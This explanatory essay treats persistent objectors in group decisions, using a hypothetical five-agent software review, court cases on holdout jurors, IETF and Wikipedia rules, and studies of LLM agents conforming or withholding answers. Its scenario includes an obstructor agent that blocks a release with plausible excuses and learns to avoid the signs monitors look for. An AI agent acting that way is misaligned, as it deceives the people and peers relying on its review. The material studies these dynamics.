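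A group can also wrongly suspect a dissenter of having a vested interest. The tobacco researcher Michael Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities before he began criticizing anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate scientific claims. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?* (2007), he writes that other advocates called him a traitor and accused him of taking tobacco companies' money, and that he was expelled from a tobacco policy mailing list. If his account is accurate, people who had good reason to fear industry-funded dissent misjudged a colleague who shared their aims.

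Accusations of bad faith can harm people other than the accused. The blog post *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who regards the ability to expect good intentions from others as a public good. He thinks attacks on people's intentions always damage it, but that the damage is sometimes worth accepting to stop someone who really is malicious.

### Can dissent do harm, and can anyone tell when?

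Biddle and Leuschner looked for a way to identify harmful dissent in science without judging motives. They began with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, of $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a major international report on climate change. They argue that the offer can't have been wrong just because it sought a particular result, since scientists working within an established theory normally expect particular results and try to obtain them. Mixed motives can't be the problem either, because a desire for credit can usefully spread researchers over rival approaches. Dissent that comes solely from political or financial motives is probably harmful, but a test for such motives would miss people who sincerely hold badly founded views, and it is extremely hard to show that someone has no other motive.

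Biddle and Leuschner then describe two ways dissent can slow research. Scientists may have to keep answering objections they have already answered, and they may become afraid to study a subject or to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allows. The climate scientist Michael Mann experienced the first after he and two colleagues published a graph of past temperatures that showed a sharp recent rise. Two critics who were not climate scientists attacked the graph, and other scientists soon found serious errors in the critics' work. A congressman nevertheless cited a newspaper article about the criticism when he demanded Mann's computer code, funding sources and research history. Mann called responding "a major time sink". The evidence for the second effect is weaker. Some climate scientists have said they softened claims for fear of attack, but Biddle and Leuschner acknowledge that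 this needs more research.

Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, points out that answering bad objections may also carry risks for onlookers. In the software review, a long argument about column names could lead an agent that joins late to think the names are a serious problem.

Biddle and Leuschner's account has four conditions. Dissent from a hypothesis *H* does epistemic harm, meaning that it impedes the growth of knowledge, if all four hold:

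1. Wrongly rejecting *H* would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different parties.

They illustrate the second and third conditions with industry-funded studies of bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles estrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked them to health harms, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry-funded studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, although toxicologists' standards call for animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

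The conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient for harm, so dissent can be harmful without meeting them. The link to harm also depends on how society works. A badly argued attack on Einstein's theory of simultaneity would hardly slow physics, because no powerful group has a use for it. In a group of agents, the harm depends on whether the decision rule gives the objector a veto.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann dispute most of these conditions, as Miller explains. They object to the second because the two sides may disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard, since one side sees a signal where the other sees noise. Miller answers that the relevant standards are agreed limits on error, which are easier to check than broad rules of method. But he adds that the usual limit may be wrong for the case. Scientists conventionally treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce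 one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. When they are testing whether a substance is harmful, 7% might be a reasonable limit, but 45% would let through results barely distinguishable from chance.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann object to the third and fourth conditions, pointing out that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS or question the safety of childhood vaccines work against drug companies' interests. Climate skepticism helps fossil fuel producers but hurts producers of alternative energy. The AIDS and vaccine cases show that Biddle and Leuschner's account would miss some of the clearest examples of harmful dissent, though strictly they don't refute it, since Biddle and Leuschner never claimed to cover every kind.

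The first condition is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about the consequences. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS say that the treatment causes the symptoms, so each side accuses the other of endangering patients. Miller would then rely on whichever view is more likely to be based on knowledge. He argues that a consensus is probably based on knowledge if its members mean the same things by their terms, draw on varied kinds of evidence and come from different social backgrounds. Four copies of one model can't offer much social diversity. His approach also means that judging whether dissent is harmful sometimes requires first considering who is likely to be right.

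Miller proposes instead that dissent is inappropriate if it comes from a politically illegitimate process, distributes the risks of error unfairly, or uses unworkable standards of evidence. His example of unworkable standards is an industry researcher who found that almost all the ladybugs that ate a genetically modified corn had died after eight days. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. But Miller leaves political debate to settle which processes are legitimate and which distributions of risk are fair, so groups that disagree about those will also disagree about whom to condemn.

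The two sides also differ over what to do about harmful dissent. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) that treating dissent as an obstacle to good policy is "both misguided and dangerous". According to Furman, they conclude that any rule for excluding bad dissent risks excluding useful dissent too, and that a society can tolerate a good deal of bad dissent if people trust its scientists. They trace the damage done by AIDS denial in South Africa largely to President Thabo Mbeki's mistrust of mainstream scientists, which led to 330,000 avoidable deaths. Miller defends the search for criteria to identify bad dissent but agrees that acting against the dissenters they identify may not always be wise.

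Biddle and Leuschner make a good case that even sincere dissent can do harm, and their critics make a good case that no simple test identifies harmful dissent. The software review gives another reason for care, because the fifth reviewer is asking for a precaution, whereas climate skeptics opposed them. If *H* is the claim that the migration is safe, wrongly rejecting it usually only delays the company, so even the obstructor in version C doesn't meet all four conditions. If *H* is the claim that the migration loses records, the conditions may apply to the majority, because reviewers who ignore the team's own testing rules to dismiss the failing test spare the company a delay and leave the risk with its customers.

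### Disagreement that argument can't settle

Some honest agents will show several of the signs of obstruction because they and their peers start from different assumptions. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, argued that people can argue productively only if they already agree on many things. A deep disagreement is a clash between framework propositions, the basic commitments on which the rest of an argument depends. Fogelin concluded that such disagreements "are not subject to rational resolution".

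Suppose the fifth agent holds that a company may never knowingly risk a customer's record, while the other four accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing one. They show that the chance is well below that, and the agent still objects. It isn't being evasive, even though it seems to ignore their replies. Its principle forbids any known risk, so no evidence about the size of a small risk would change its mind.

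Other philosophers have resisted Fogelin's pessimism, including Lugg (1986) in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic: No Cause for Alarm*. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, explains that some readers take Fogelin to mean that certain principles by their very nature make rational argument impossible, while others take him to mean that argument can fail because the parties lack common ground. The second reading is more hopeful for a group of reviewers, who may share more than they realize. They could agree, for example, that the company's written policy sets the acceptable risk, and then argue about what the policy requires. Even if they find no common ground, discovering that they disagree about a principle lets them stop repeating tests that can't settle it.

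### How much can a sign prove?

Even if a sign is much more common among obstructors than among honest dissenters, most of the dissenters who show it may be honest, because honest dissenters far outnumber obstructors. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 persistent dissenters are obstructing and 9,500 are honest, and that the sign appears in 80% of the obstructors and 20% of the honest dissenters. Then 400 obstructors and 1,900 honest dissenters show the sign, so only about 17% of those who show it are obstructing.

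Further signs with the same rates raise the probability quickly if they are independent within each group. Independence here means that an obstructor that shows one sign is no more likely than other obstructors to show the next, and the same is true of honest dissenters.

| Signs present | Obstructors who show them | Honest dissenters who show them | Probability of obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
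| One | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Two | 320 | 380 | 46% |
| Three | 256 | 76 | 77% |

The odds that an agent is an obstructor start at 1 to 19 and multiply by four with each sign, because each sign is four times as common among obstructors as among honest dissenters. A group that excluded everyone who showed two signs would remove more honest dissenters than obstructors. If it waited for three, it would still exclude 76 honest agents and would miss 244 of the 500 obstructors.

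The result depends just as much on the initial estimate of how many persistent dissenters are obstructing. If that share were only 1%, three independent signs would give a 39% probability of obstruction. The group also can't count persistence as a further sign, because the calculation already covers only agents that persist.

In practice, signs of obstruction are seldom independent, because one innocent cause can produce several. For example, an agent that can no longer see earlier messages will fail to answer replies, repeat itself and reopen settled questions. Suppose that 60% of honest dissenters who show one sign also show a second, compared with 80% of obstructors. The probability that an agent showing two signs is an obstructor is then 22%, compared with 46% if the signs were independent. If the signs always appeared together, the probability after three signs would be 17%, the same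 as for one sign.

The observers can introduce a similar error. A reviewer that already suspects the fifth agent may read its next ambiguous message as further evidence, and if the four reviewers are copies of one model, all four may make the same mistake. Obstructors can also learn which signs the group looks for and avoid them, for example by giving plausible excuses, as the sabotage manual recommends. The 80% rate would then fall, while honest agents, who have no reason to hide the signs, would show them as often as before. Finding the true rates requires measurements from real discussions.

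## How do juries, standards bodies and Wikipedia treat a persistent objector?

Human institutions must deal with persistent objectors without knowing how many of them are obstructing. A U.S. federal criminal jury must be unanimous, so a single juror can prevent a verdict. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, lets a group go ahead over an objection once the group has properly answered it. Wikipedia's editors also work by consensus, but almost anyone can join them and they can't wait for everybody to agree.

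### Jurors who doubt and jurors who refuse

A juror who holds out for acquittal may have weighed the evidence and still have a reasonable doubt, in which case she is doing what the law requires. But she may also be refusing to deliberate with the other jurors, or refusing to follow the law. Lawyers call it nullification when a juror votes to acquit whatever the evidence, perhaps because she thinks the law is unjust. People outside the jury room can't tell these cases apart, because the vote is "not guilty" in all of them.

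Rule 23(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge excuse a juror for "just cause" during deliberations and accept a verdict from the other eleven. Three federal appeals courts have decided how sure the judge must be that the juror isn't simply unpersuaded.

The rule they built on comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Warren Brown* (1987). Nine members of a religious group were on trial for racketeering and fraud. About five weeks into deliberations, a juror named Bernard Spriggs wrote to the judge that he could not carry out his duties. The judge asked whether he disliked the racketeering law and couldn't follow it. Spriggs agreed, but then said the problem was "the way it's written and the way the evidence has been presented". The judge thought his reasons were not entirely clear, but decided that more questions would intrude on the jury's secrecy, and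 dismissed him for refusing to follow the law. The other eleven jurors convicted all nine defendants.

The D.C. Circuit reversed the convictions. It held that a judge must refuse a request to discharge a juror if the record shows any possibility that the request stems from the juror's view of the evidence. The judge can then send the juror back to deliberate or declare a mistrial.

Spriggs had asked to leave, but in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Thomas* (1997), other jurors complained about Juror No. 5, the only Black juror in a drug trial whose defendants were all Black. They said first that he squeaked his shoe and rustled cough drop wrappers in court, and later that he shouted at them, called them racists and nearly struck one of them. One juror, however, told the judge that the others were picking on Juror No. 5.

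The jurors also disagreed about why he wanted to acquit. Some said he favored the defendants because they were his "people", or that he thought they had sold drugs out of economic necessity. Four recalled him saying that the evidence was insufficient or unreliable, and he told the judge that he wanted "substantive evidence" of guilt. The judge concluded that the juror would not convict regardless of the evidence, and removed him on a Friday. The remaining jurors convicted seven defendants the following Monday.

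The Second Circuit agreed with the trial judge that nullification is a valid reason to remove a juror, a question *Brown* had left open. But it vacated the convictions, because a judge may remove a juror for nullification only if the record leaves no doubt that the juror is deliberately disregarding the law. An honest misunderstanding of the law isn't enough. The court did not rule out removing a juror for disruptive conduct such as shouting or threats, but it found that the trial judge had removed this juror largely for his supposed motive.

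The third case, the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. John Fife Symington III* (1999), concerned a juror's ability to deliberate. Prosecutors accused Symington, a governor of Arizona, of lying to lenders about his finances. The other jurors reported that one juror, Cotey, apparently in her mid-70s, lost track of discussions and couldn't say what she had just voted on. Some also complained that she wouldn't explain her views. Cotey told the judge that she was still looking through the case and didn't like being "bullied". The judge replaced her with an alternate for being "either unwilling or unable to deliberate", and the new jury convicted Symington on seven counts.

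The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a judge must keep a juror if there is any reasonable possibility that the push to remove her stems from her views on the merits. The court included the word "reasonable" because almost anything is possible, and without it the rule might prevent every dismissal. In practice, a judge must be firmly convinced that the complaint has nothing to do with which side the juror is on before dismissing her.

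One of the three judges accepted this test but thought Cotey failed it. He pointed out that the majority relied on a few fragments from 101 pages of interviews, in which juror after juror described confusion. The presiding juror had said that the problem was Cotey's ability rather than her willingness. The majority replied that if Cotey had agreed with the other jurors on everything, they would probably never have noticed the problem.

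Both could be right. Cotey may have been confused, and the others may have complained mainly because her confusion was preventing a verdict. The court said only that if she was unfit to continue, the remedy might have been a mistrial. The majority's reply also suggests that the four software reviewers could ask themselves whether they would object to the fifth agent's rambling messages if those messages favored the release.

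### Why a possibility is enough to protect a juror

The rule exists mainly because the right to a unanimous verdict would mean little if a judge could remove whoever was unconvinced. Wrongly removing a juror can also do more harm than wrongly keeping one. If an obstructive juror stays, the jury may deadlock and the government may have to try the case again, but if a judge removes an honest juror, people may go to prison even though the prosecution failed to persuade the jury that heard their case.

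Judges also have poor evidence about a juror's motive. They can't question jurors closely about their reasoning, because jurors who expect their arguments to become public may stop speaking freely. Most of what a judge hears therefore comes from the majority, and the Second Circuit warned that a majority may come to believe a holdout is refusing to follow the law just because she disagrees. It also feared that a lower standard of proof would encourage judges to keep questioning jurors until they had enough evidence to take a side.

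The standard for removing a juror is much higher than probability alone would suggest. In the earlier example, three independent signs raised the probability of obstruction to 77%, but a federal judge who was only 77% sure would have to keep the juror. As a result, a juror who intends to nullify can stay on the jury as long as she talks about the evidence. The Second Circuit called its rule imperfect and accepted that some misconduct would go uncorrected.

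Judges can still remove jurors who make their refusal plain. The Second Circuit cited an Eleventh Circuit case in which a juror wrote that her religious beliefs prevented her from accepting a guilty verdict on any charge. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Wilkerson* (2020), a juror said that she disagreed with the law and could not apply it, and the court upheld her dismissal.

Judges can more easily use evidence from outside the jury room. In *United States v. Spruill*, the trial judge had established a juror's outside bias without intruding on the deliberations, and the Second Circuit held that the strict rule from *Thomas* didn't apply. A judge can also investigate threats and family ties to a party without asking what the juror thinks of the case.

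Courts also expect judges to try milder measures before removing a juror. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Litwin* (2020), the trial judge had removed a juror, a former criminal defense lawyer, after other jurors complained about her. The judge hadn't cleared up the juror's apparent confusion about an instruction or given the jury more guidance, and the appeals court counted both omissions against the dismissal.

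### Urging a deadlocked jury to reconsider

When a jury reports that it is stuck, the judge may give an Allen charge, a milder but heavily criticized measure named after the Supreme Court's 1896 decision in *Allen v. United States*. In the original version, the judge urges the jurors to listen to one another. The judge tells a dissenter to ask whether her doubt is reasonable if most jurors favor conviction and her doubt has made no impression on so many equally honest and intelligent people, and tells the minority to question its judgment likewise if most favor acquittal.

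Critics object that the instruction puts pressure on the minority whichever way the jury leans, and gives it no new reason to change its mind. A juror who has been the lone holdout for days may hear it as an order to give in. This could lead to conformity, or to withholding, where a juror votes guilty but still has her doubt. Some federal appeals courts have rejected the original wording. A common alternative asks all jurors to reconsider but tells them not to give up an honest conviction just to reach a verdict. The Supreme Court has not banned such instructions, and in *Lowenfield v. Phelps* (1988) it judged whether one was coercive by looking at all the circumstances.

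The original charge has some merit. If eleven people had each studied the evidence separately and reached the same conclusion, a twelfth would have some reason to doubt her own. But jurors who have argued together for a week are no longer independent, and four copies of one model may not have been independent even at the start. Prompting the fifth reviewer to reconsider because four equally capable agents disagreed would overstate the evidence against its view.

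In *United States v. Samet* (S.D.N.Y. 2002), a federal trial judge had to consider what to do when a juror could not continue because of the strain of being in the minority. Excusing such a juror for incapacity risks rewarding the majority for wearing her down.

### Answering an objection without accepting it

IETF working groups require only "rough consensus", so no single member has a veto. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. If the group has really considered a technical problem and decided that the drawbacks of fixing it outweigh the benefits, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. The chair must explain the reasoning to the objector, who can appeal.

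A group may dismiss an objection only after considering it, however many people support the proposal. In one of Resnick's examples, 100 people support a new protocol (a set of rules for how computers communicate), but a few warn that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers them, there is no consensus.

Resnick also describes the reverse case. A handful of experts choose a well-tested algorithm over one member's more elegant alternative, after explaining that the alternative carries more risk. That member then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues from his company, to demand his version. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. The chair can then declare rough consensus, even with five people in favor and 100 against.

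The group also still has to answer a technical objection if the person who raised it leaves or gives up because she is tired of arguing. This guards against the kind of loss Asch observed when a dissenting partner gave in.

When someone keeps making the same point, Resnick advises the chair to state the objection, say that the group has answered it, and declare rough consensus unless somebody raises a different objection. The objector can then explain what the answer missed if the chair has misunderstood, but if the objector only repeats the point, the group can move on without deciding whether the objection is sincere. Resnick also suggests asking who cannot live with a proposal instead of whether everyone is happy with it, which separates serious problems from matters of taste.

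This depends heavily on the chair, who needs enough technical knowledge to recognize a good answer and enough independence to tell a large majority that it hasn't given one. Resnick's account is also guidance rather than a binding procedure, and he admits that many IETF groups don't follow it.

### Losing the right to post

The IETF can override an objection without removing the objector, and it has separate rules for removing people who disrupt the discussion. Rose (2004), in *A Practice for Revoking Posting Rights to IETF Mailing Lists*, compares repeated off-topic or inflammatory messages to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a computer with traffic so that nobody else can use it. He contrasts such "bad faith" disruption with a lone dissenter whose view the group discusses but doesn't adopt. He considers it acceptable, if unfortunate, for a working group to fail to agree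 because of honest disagreement.

Under Rose's procedure, a member of the IETF's steering group proposes a ban and cites the person's messages that appear abusive. The community discusses the proposal in public, and then the steering group decides. If it approves, the person can no longer post to the mailing list, and those who run other IETF lists may exclude them too. The ban should normally last at least a year, but the person can appeal it and can still receive the list's messages. Temporary suspensions are simpler, because *Updates to RFC 2418 Regarding the Management of IETF Mailing Lists* (Wasserman, 2004) lets working group chairs impose them.

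The IETF adopted a replacement for both in February 2026, but the old procedures remain in force until the steering group approves detailed new ones. *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026) sets up a team of moderators and states that nobody is disruptive solely for being outside the rough consensus. Moderators and chairs can limit how often someone posts, review messages before they appear, or suspend the person, but should do no more than necessary. A person's past technical contributions don't count for or against them.

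Anyone can challenge a moderation decision, first with the responsible official, then with the steering group, and finally with the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a senior oversight committee. The IAB (2026) requires an appeal to identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought, and to arrive within two months. Someone suspended indefinitely may ask to return after a year, and once a year after that. They can't appeal a refusal, because Eggert and Lear wanted to keep endless appeals from becoming another way to obstruct.

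### Wikipedia and the editor who won't drop it

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, editors should take one another's legitimate concerns into account while following the site's other policies. Consensus requires neither unanimity nor a vote. When a discussion stalls, an uninvolved editor can close it and is supposed to weigh the quality of the arguments and their basis in policy instead of counting supporters. Editors can reopen a settled question, especially if they have new evidence or arguments, but taking the same complaint from one noticeboard to another in search of a better answer counts as forum shopping.

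Wikipedia's guideline on good faith tells editors to assume that others are trying to help, even when their edits do damage, unless there is obvious evidence to the contrary. In practice, editors often don't have to judge someone's motives, because the guideline on disruptive editing also covers people who mean well. Under that guideline, editors who keep pressing a point long after others have considered and rejected it are disruptive, even if they believe they are right, when this gets in the way of improving the encyclopedia.

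Wikipedia editors usually start by discussing the problem on the article's talk page, then ask for outside opinions and issue warnings. If the conduct continues, an administrator can block the account from editing. The community or the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors, can also ban someone from a topic or the whole site. People who report an editor are expected to link to the specific edits at issue. Blocks are meant to prevent further disruption rather than to punish, and editors can appeal them. By informal convention, banned editors who stay away for six months and promise to change can ask for another chance.

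### Three standards for the same objector

The rules for removing an objector differ as follows.

| | Federal juries | IETF | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Trial judge, subject to appeal | Chairs, moderators or steering group, depending on the sanction | An administrator, the community or the Arbitration Committee |
| What proof they need | No reasonable possibility (in some courts, no possibility) that the complaint stems from the juror's view of the case | Disruptive messages | A pattern of disruptive edits |
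| Motive or conduct | Motive, if the charge is refusing to follow the law | Mainly conduct | Mainly conduct |
| Whether they can undo it | The juror doesn't return, but an appeals court can order a new trial | Appeal, or a request to return after a year | Appeal, or a later request to return |

The three systems would treat the stubborn agent in version B of the software review differently. As a juror, it could probably stay and block the verdict. In an IETF working group, the chair would note that a peer had answered its worry about power cuts, and the release would go ahead. On Wikipedia, other editors would tell it to drop the subject and might eventually ban it from the topic, even if nobody doubted its sincerity.

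The obstructor in version C could avoid being removed from a jury by presenting every excuse as doubt about the evidence. An IETF chair would make the group address the backup schedule and would not need to work out why the agent raised it.

A group of agents could borrow the IETF's approach with little change. It could keep a list of open objections, record the answer to each, and leave an objection on the list even if the agent that raised it gives in or disappears. Counting unanswered objections is also safer than counting votes when someone can easily start 100 more copies of an agent. But one of the agents, or a person, would have to act as chair, and a chair that is another copy of the same model may share the majority's mistakes.

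Courts require very strong proof before removing a juror partly because deliberations are secret. Nobody can check a transcript of the jury room, but developers can usually record agents' instructions, tool use and every message they exchange. If an engineer finds that someone told the fifth agent to keep the old database running until the end of the month, she has evidence of something like the outside bias in *Spruill* and does not have to guess the agent's motives from its arguments. If the only evidence is that four agents find the fifth unreasonable, the courts' suspicion of the majority applies to agents too.

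Suspensions depend on reputation and memory. An engineer suspended from a mailing list for a year loses some standing, and she may return having thought about why it happened. An agent with no memory between tasks learns nothing from a suspension, and its operator can start a fresh copy under another name. Rose was already worried in 2004 about people who got around a ban by changing their email address. Correcting an agent's instructions, repairing its tools or replacing its model is equivalent to a person changing, and any of these could justify readmitting it within minutes.

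## Do AI agents give way too easily or hold out too long?

Juries, standards bodies and Wikipedia need rules for persistent objectors because some people won't give in. Experiments with language models more often find the opposite problem, in which agents drop correct answers when their peers disagree, though in some experiments the agents hardly change their positions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because whenever a lone agent with the right answer gives way, a mistaken majority has held out. The same failed discussion can therefore count as evidence that agents give way too easily or that they hold out too long. The results also depend on what the experimenters gave the agents at the start, such as a question, a private fact or a role to play.

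### How much do peers change an agent's answer?

An agent that changes its answer after reading its peers' answers might have changed it anyway, because language models often revise an answer when asked to think again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of peers from the effect of being asked again. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, independently answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy reconsidered its first answer in each of three conditions. It read nothing new in the first, its peers' answers in the second, and both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

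The copies changed 37% of their answers after reading nothing new and 47% after reading their peers' answers. In 55% of the cases where a copy changed its answer after reading its peers' answers, it also changed its answer when it read nothing new. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted those changes as peer influence too.

To isolate the peers' influence, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which a copy kept its answer when it read nothing new. In 29% of them, the copy switched to a peer's answer once it saw what the peers had chosen. The peers had given no reasons at this point, so these 960 switches are close to pure conformity. The switches corrected a mistake in 349 cases, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316. Switching helped slightly more often than it hurt, and it might have helped more if the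 peers had been right more often. Among the 3,277 cases, about half of those in which the copy started out wrong had no peer with the right answer.

A follow-up experiment controlled how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer, and this greatly affected the agent's own accuracy. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peers were correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The first correct peer raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the second raised it by another 47.

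The group's vote was no more accurate when the copies read one another's reasoning than when they reconsidered alone. The majority was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions either way. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning made 107 majority answers newly right and 107 newly wrong, and it used 57% more text. These results are for GPT-4o, and models differ in how often they change an answer with nothing new to read. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

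Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *Who Convinced Whom?*, with three small open-weight models. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer and made the agent choose again before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, this early choice matched the new answer in 65% of changes after debate, compared with 22% after reflection alone. The gaps were smaller for the other two models. Many agents had apparently settled on an answer before writing their reasons for it, though they had already read their peers' reasons and may have been influenced by them. Debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers than reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model.

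### Going along without being persuaded

*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested what remains inside a model after it gives in to its peers. Each question depended on an intermediate fact that nobody mentioned. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, an agent needs to know that the building is in Spain. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, like the confederates in Asch's conformity experiments. Agents gave in on 8% of questions with Qwen3.5-4B, 25% with Gemma-4-E4B, 39% with Qwen3.6-27B and 90% with Llama-3.1-8B.

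Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model is ready to produce, to examine an agent's internal activity as it began to state its peers' answer. Their score was how often the original intermediate fact ranked among the top 100 candidates, minus the rate for an unrelated fact. A score of 1 would mean that the lens always found the original fact and never the unrelated one. Agents that had given in scored 0.85 with the smaller Qwen model, 0.22 with the larger one and 0.24 with Gemma. Llama scored only 0.03, but 0.25 when the researchers hid the agent's own first answer from it.

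Ni and Zou call such agents silent dissenters, though they stress that a model can represent a fact without believing it. They also strengthened the internal representation of the original fact in agents that had given in. At the best setting, this brought back the original answer in 41% of cases with the smaller Qwen model and 19% with the larger, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated fact. It did nothing for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. The evidence that an agent's original answer can be recovered is therefore good for the smaller Qwen model, weaker for the larger one and missing for the other two models. When copies of each model debated freely, counting the answers the lens favored was no more accurate in the first round than counting the answers the agents stated.

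Agents can also change their private answers without saying so. In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while one or three of them kept arguing for the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other agents for their private answers. With no agent arguing for the false answer, 0.6% of agents ended with it. This rose to 44.8% with one advocate and 60.5% with three.

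With three advocates present, the other agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. This is the reverse of withholding, and resembles the finding that human minorities influence private opinions more than public ones. When asked specifically for their own view, the agents repeated 86% of their false answers, so they weren't just reporting what the group had said. Agents that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

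### When does a correct minority die out?

Mansuri and colleagues built a mathematical model of how withholding affects a group. Each agent has a private answer and a stated answer, either of which may be right or wrong, and its peers see only the stated one. In every round, the agent checks which answer the majority of several peers most recently stated.

If the majority disagrees with the agent's private answer, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. If it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability *a*, the internalization rate.

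Otherwise, or if the majority agrees with it, the agent states its private answer. It then reconsiders with a probability of ρ times the share of its peers' statements that disagree with it. If it reconsiders, it arrives at the correct answer with probability *r*. The net correction rate, γ = ρ(2*r* − 1), is the rate of moving to the correct answer, ρ*r*, minus the rate of moving away from it, ρ(1 − *r*).

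The hardest case is a large group in which almost everyone is wrong. Every agent that is right then faces a wrong majority. The question is whether such agents become more numerous or die out, and three quantities decide it:

- A share *c*(1 − *a*) of them withhold their answer but keep it in private.
- A share (1 − *c*)(1 − ρ(1 − *r*)) state their answer and don't reconsider their way out of it.
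- Those who speak also win converts. If each agent sees *q* peers, about *q* agents see any one correct statement. It makes up 1/*q* of what each of them sees, so each reconsiders with probability ρ/*q* and gets the right answer with probability *r*. That comes to ρ*r* converts per speaker, or (1 − *c*)ρ*r* for each agent that is right.

Adding the three gives the growth factor

Λ = 1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

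The correct minority grows if Λ is greater than 1, which means that (1 − *c*)γ must be greater than *ca*. In words, the correction that comes from speaking up has to outweigh the loss from withholding and then adopting the majority's answer. (Converts appear one round later, which affects how fast the minority grows but not whether it does.) Solving for *c* gives the critical withholding rate:

*c*<sup>∗</sup> = γ / (γ + *a*).

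If ρ is 1, *r* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.5, then γ is 0.6 and *c*<sup>∗</sup> is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Suppose 100 agents in a group of many thousands have the right answer. If 40% of them withhold, 20 of those 40 keep the right answer and 20 adopt the wrong one. Of the 60 that speak, 12 talk themselves out of the right answer, and the other 48 keep it and win 48 converts. The minority grows to 20 + 48 + 48 = 116. If 70% withhold, it shrinks to 35 + 24 + 24 = 83.

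In this model, if agents withhold their answers but never adopt the ones they pretend to hold, *a* is zero and *c*<sup>∗</sup> is 1, so the minority can grow as long as anyone speaks. But if reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin, γ is zero and a small minority can't grow even when all its members speak. The threshold concerns only whether a correct minority can overturn a wrong majority. Above it, a group can still end up right if enough of its members started out right.

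### Testing the threshold on nine models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the idea with nine language models on a mock hiring panel of five agents. All five read a briefing with three points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. The agents also had private notes, with enough further points to show that the stronger candidate was the better choice if the panel combined them. In each of three rounds, an agent stated its recommendation, could share one of its notes, and gave its private answer in response to a separate query.

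The researchers estimated the rates from these records and calculated how far each group was above or below its threshold. The further a group's withholding rate rose above its threshold, the less the discussion improved on a vote taken beforehand. They found the same pattern on HiddenBench (another set of hidden profile tasks) and on a set of medical cases, but no clear pattern on questions that required several facts in sequence. As expected, agents on the hiring panel withheld least when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement, and most when told to value cohesion.

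Models that reason at length before they answer withheld less than the others, but they adopted the majority's answer in private so often that they stayed above their thresholds under all three instructions. Switching reasoning off (or, for one model, down to its lowest setting) increased both the net correction rate and the benefit of discussion in all six models tested. Reasoning models also tended to share only notes that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that doesn't reason this way, shared more of the decisive notes and gained more from discussion.

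The researchers also directly controlled whether agents withheld their private answers, using four models. When they replaced every stated answer with the majority's, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. When they replaced each stated answer with the agent's private one, only GPT-4o-mini improved, because the other three models were already stating their private answers. Encouraging candor would have achieved little for those three.

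These results support the model's ranking of groups better than its account of what happens inside them. An agent counts as withholding whenever it states the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the previous round, even if new evidence has just persuaded it. For the reasoning models, the shared evidence and the agent's latest private answer both favored the majority in most of these rounds, so these agents may have been responding sensibly to misleading evidence. The mathematical model also doesn't account for facts, so it underestimates how often a wrong group recovers after someone shares a decisive note. Agents that saw more dissent reconsidered more in only a minority of the settings, although the derivation assumes that they always do.

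### Facts that only one agent knows

In Anthropic's hidden profile experiment, groups chose between two options, such as two properties to buy, in 400 discussions per model. With every model except Claude Mythos 5, groups chose correctly less than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The shared facts were misleading, and discussion did too little to correct the impression they gave.

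Anthropic compares the result with human groups, whose members either never mention what they alone know or stop pressing it once a consensus has formed. Only an agent that stops pressing has given way. One that never mentions what it knows may not have realized that it mattered, in which case telling it to be firmer wouldn't help.

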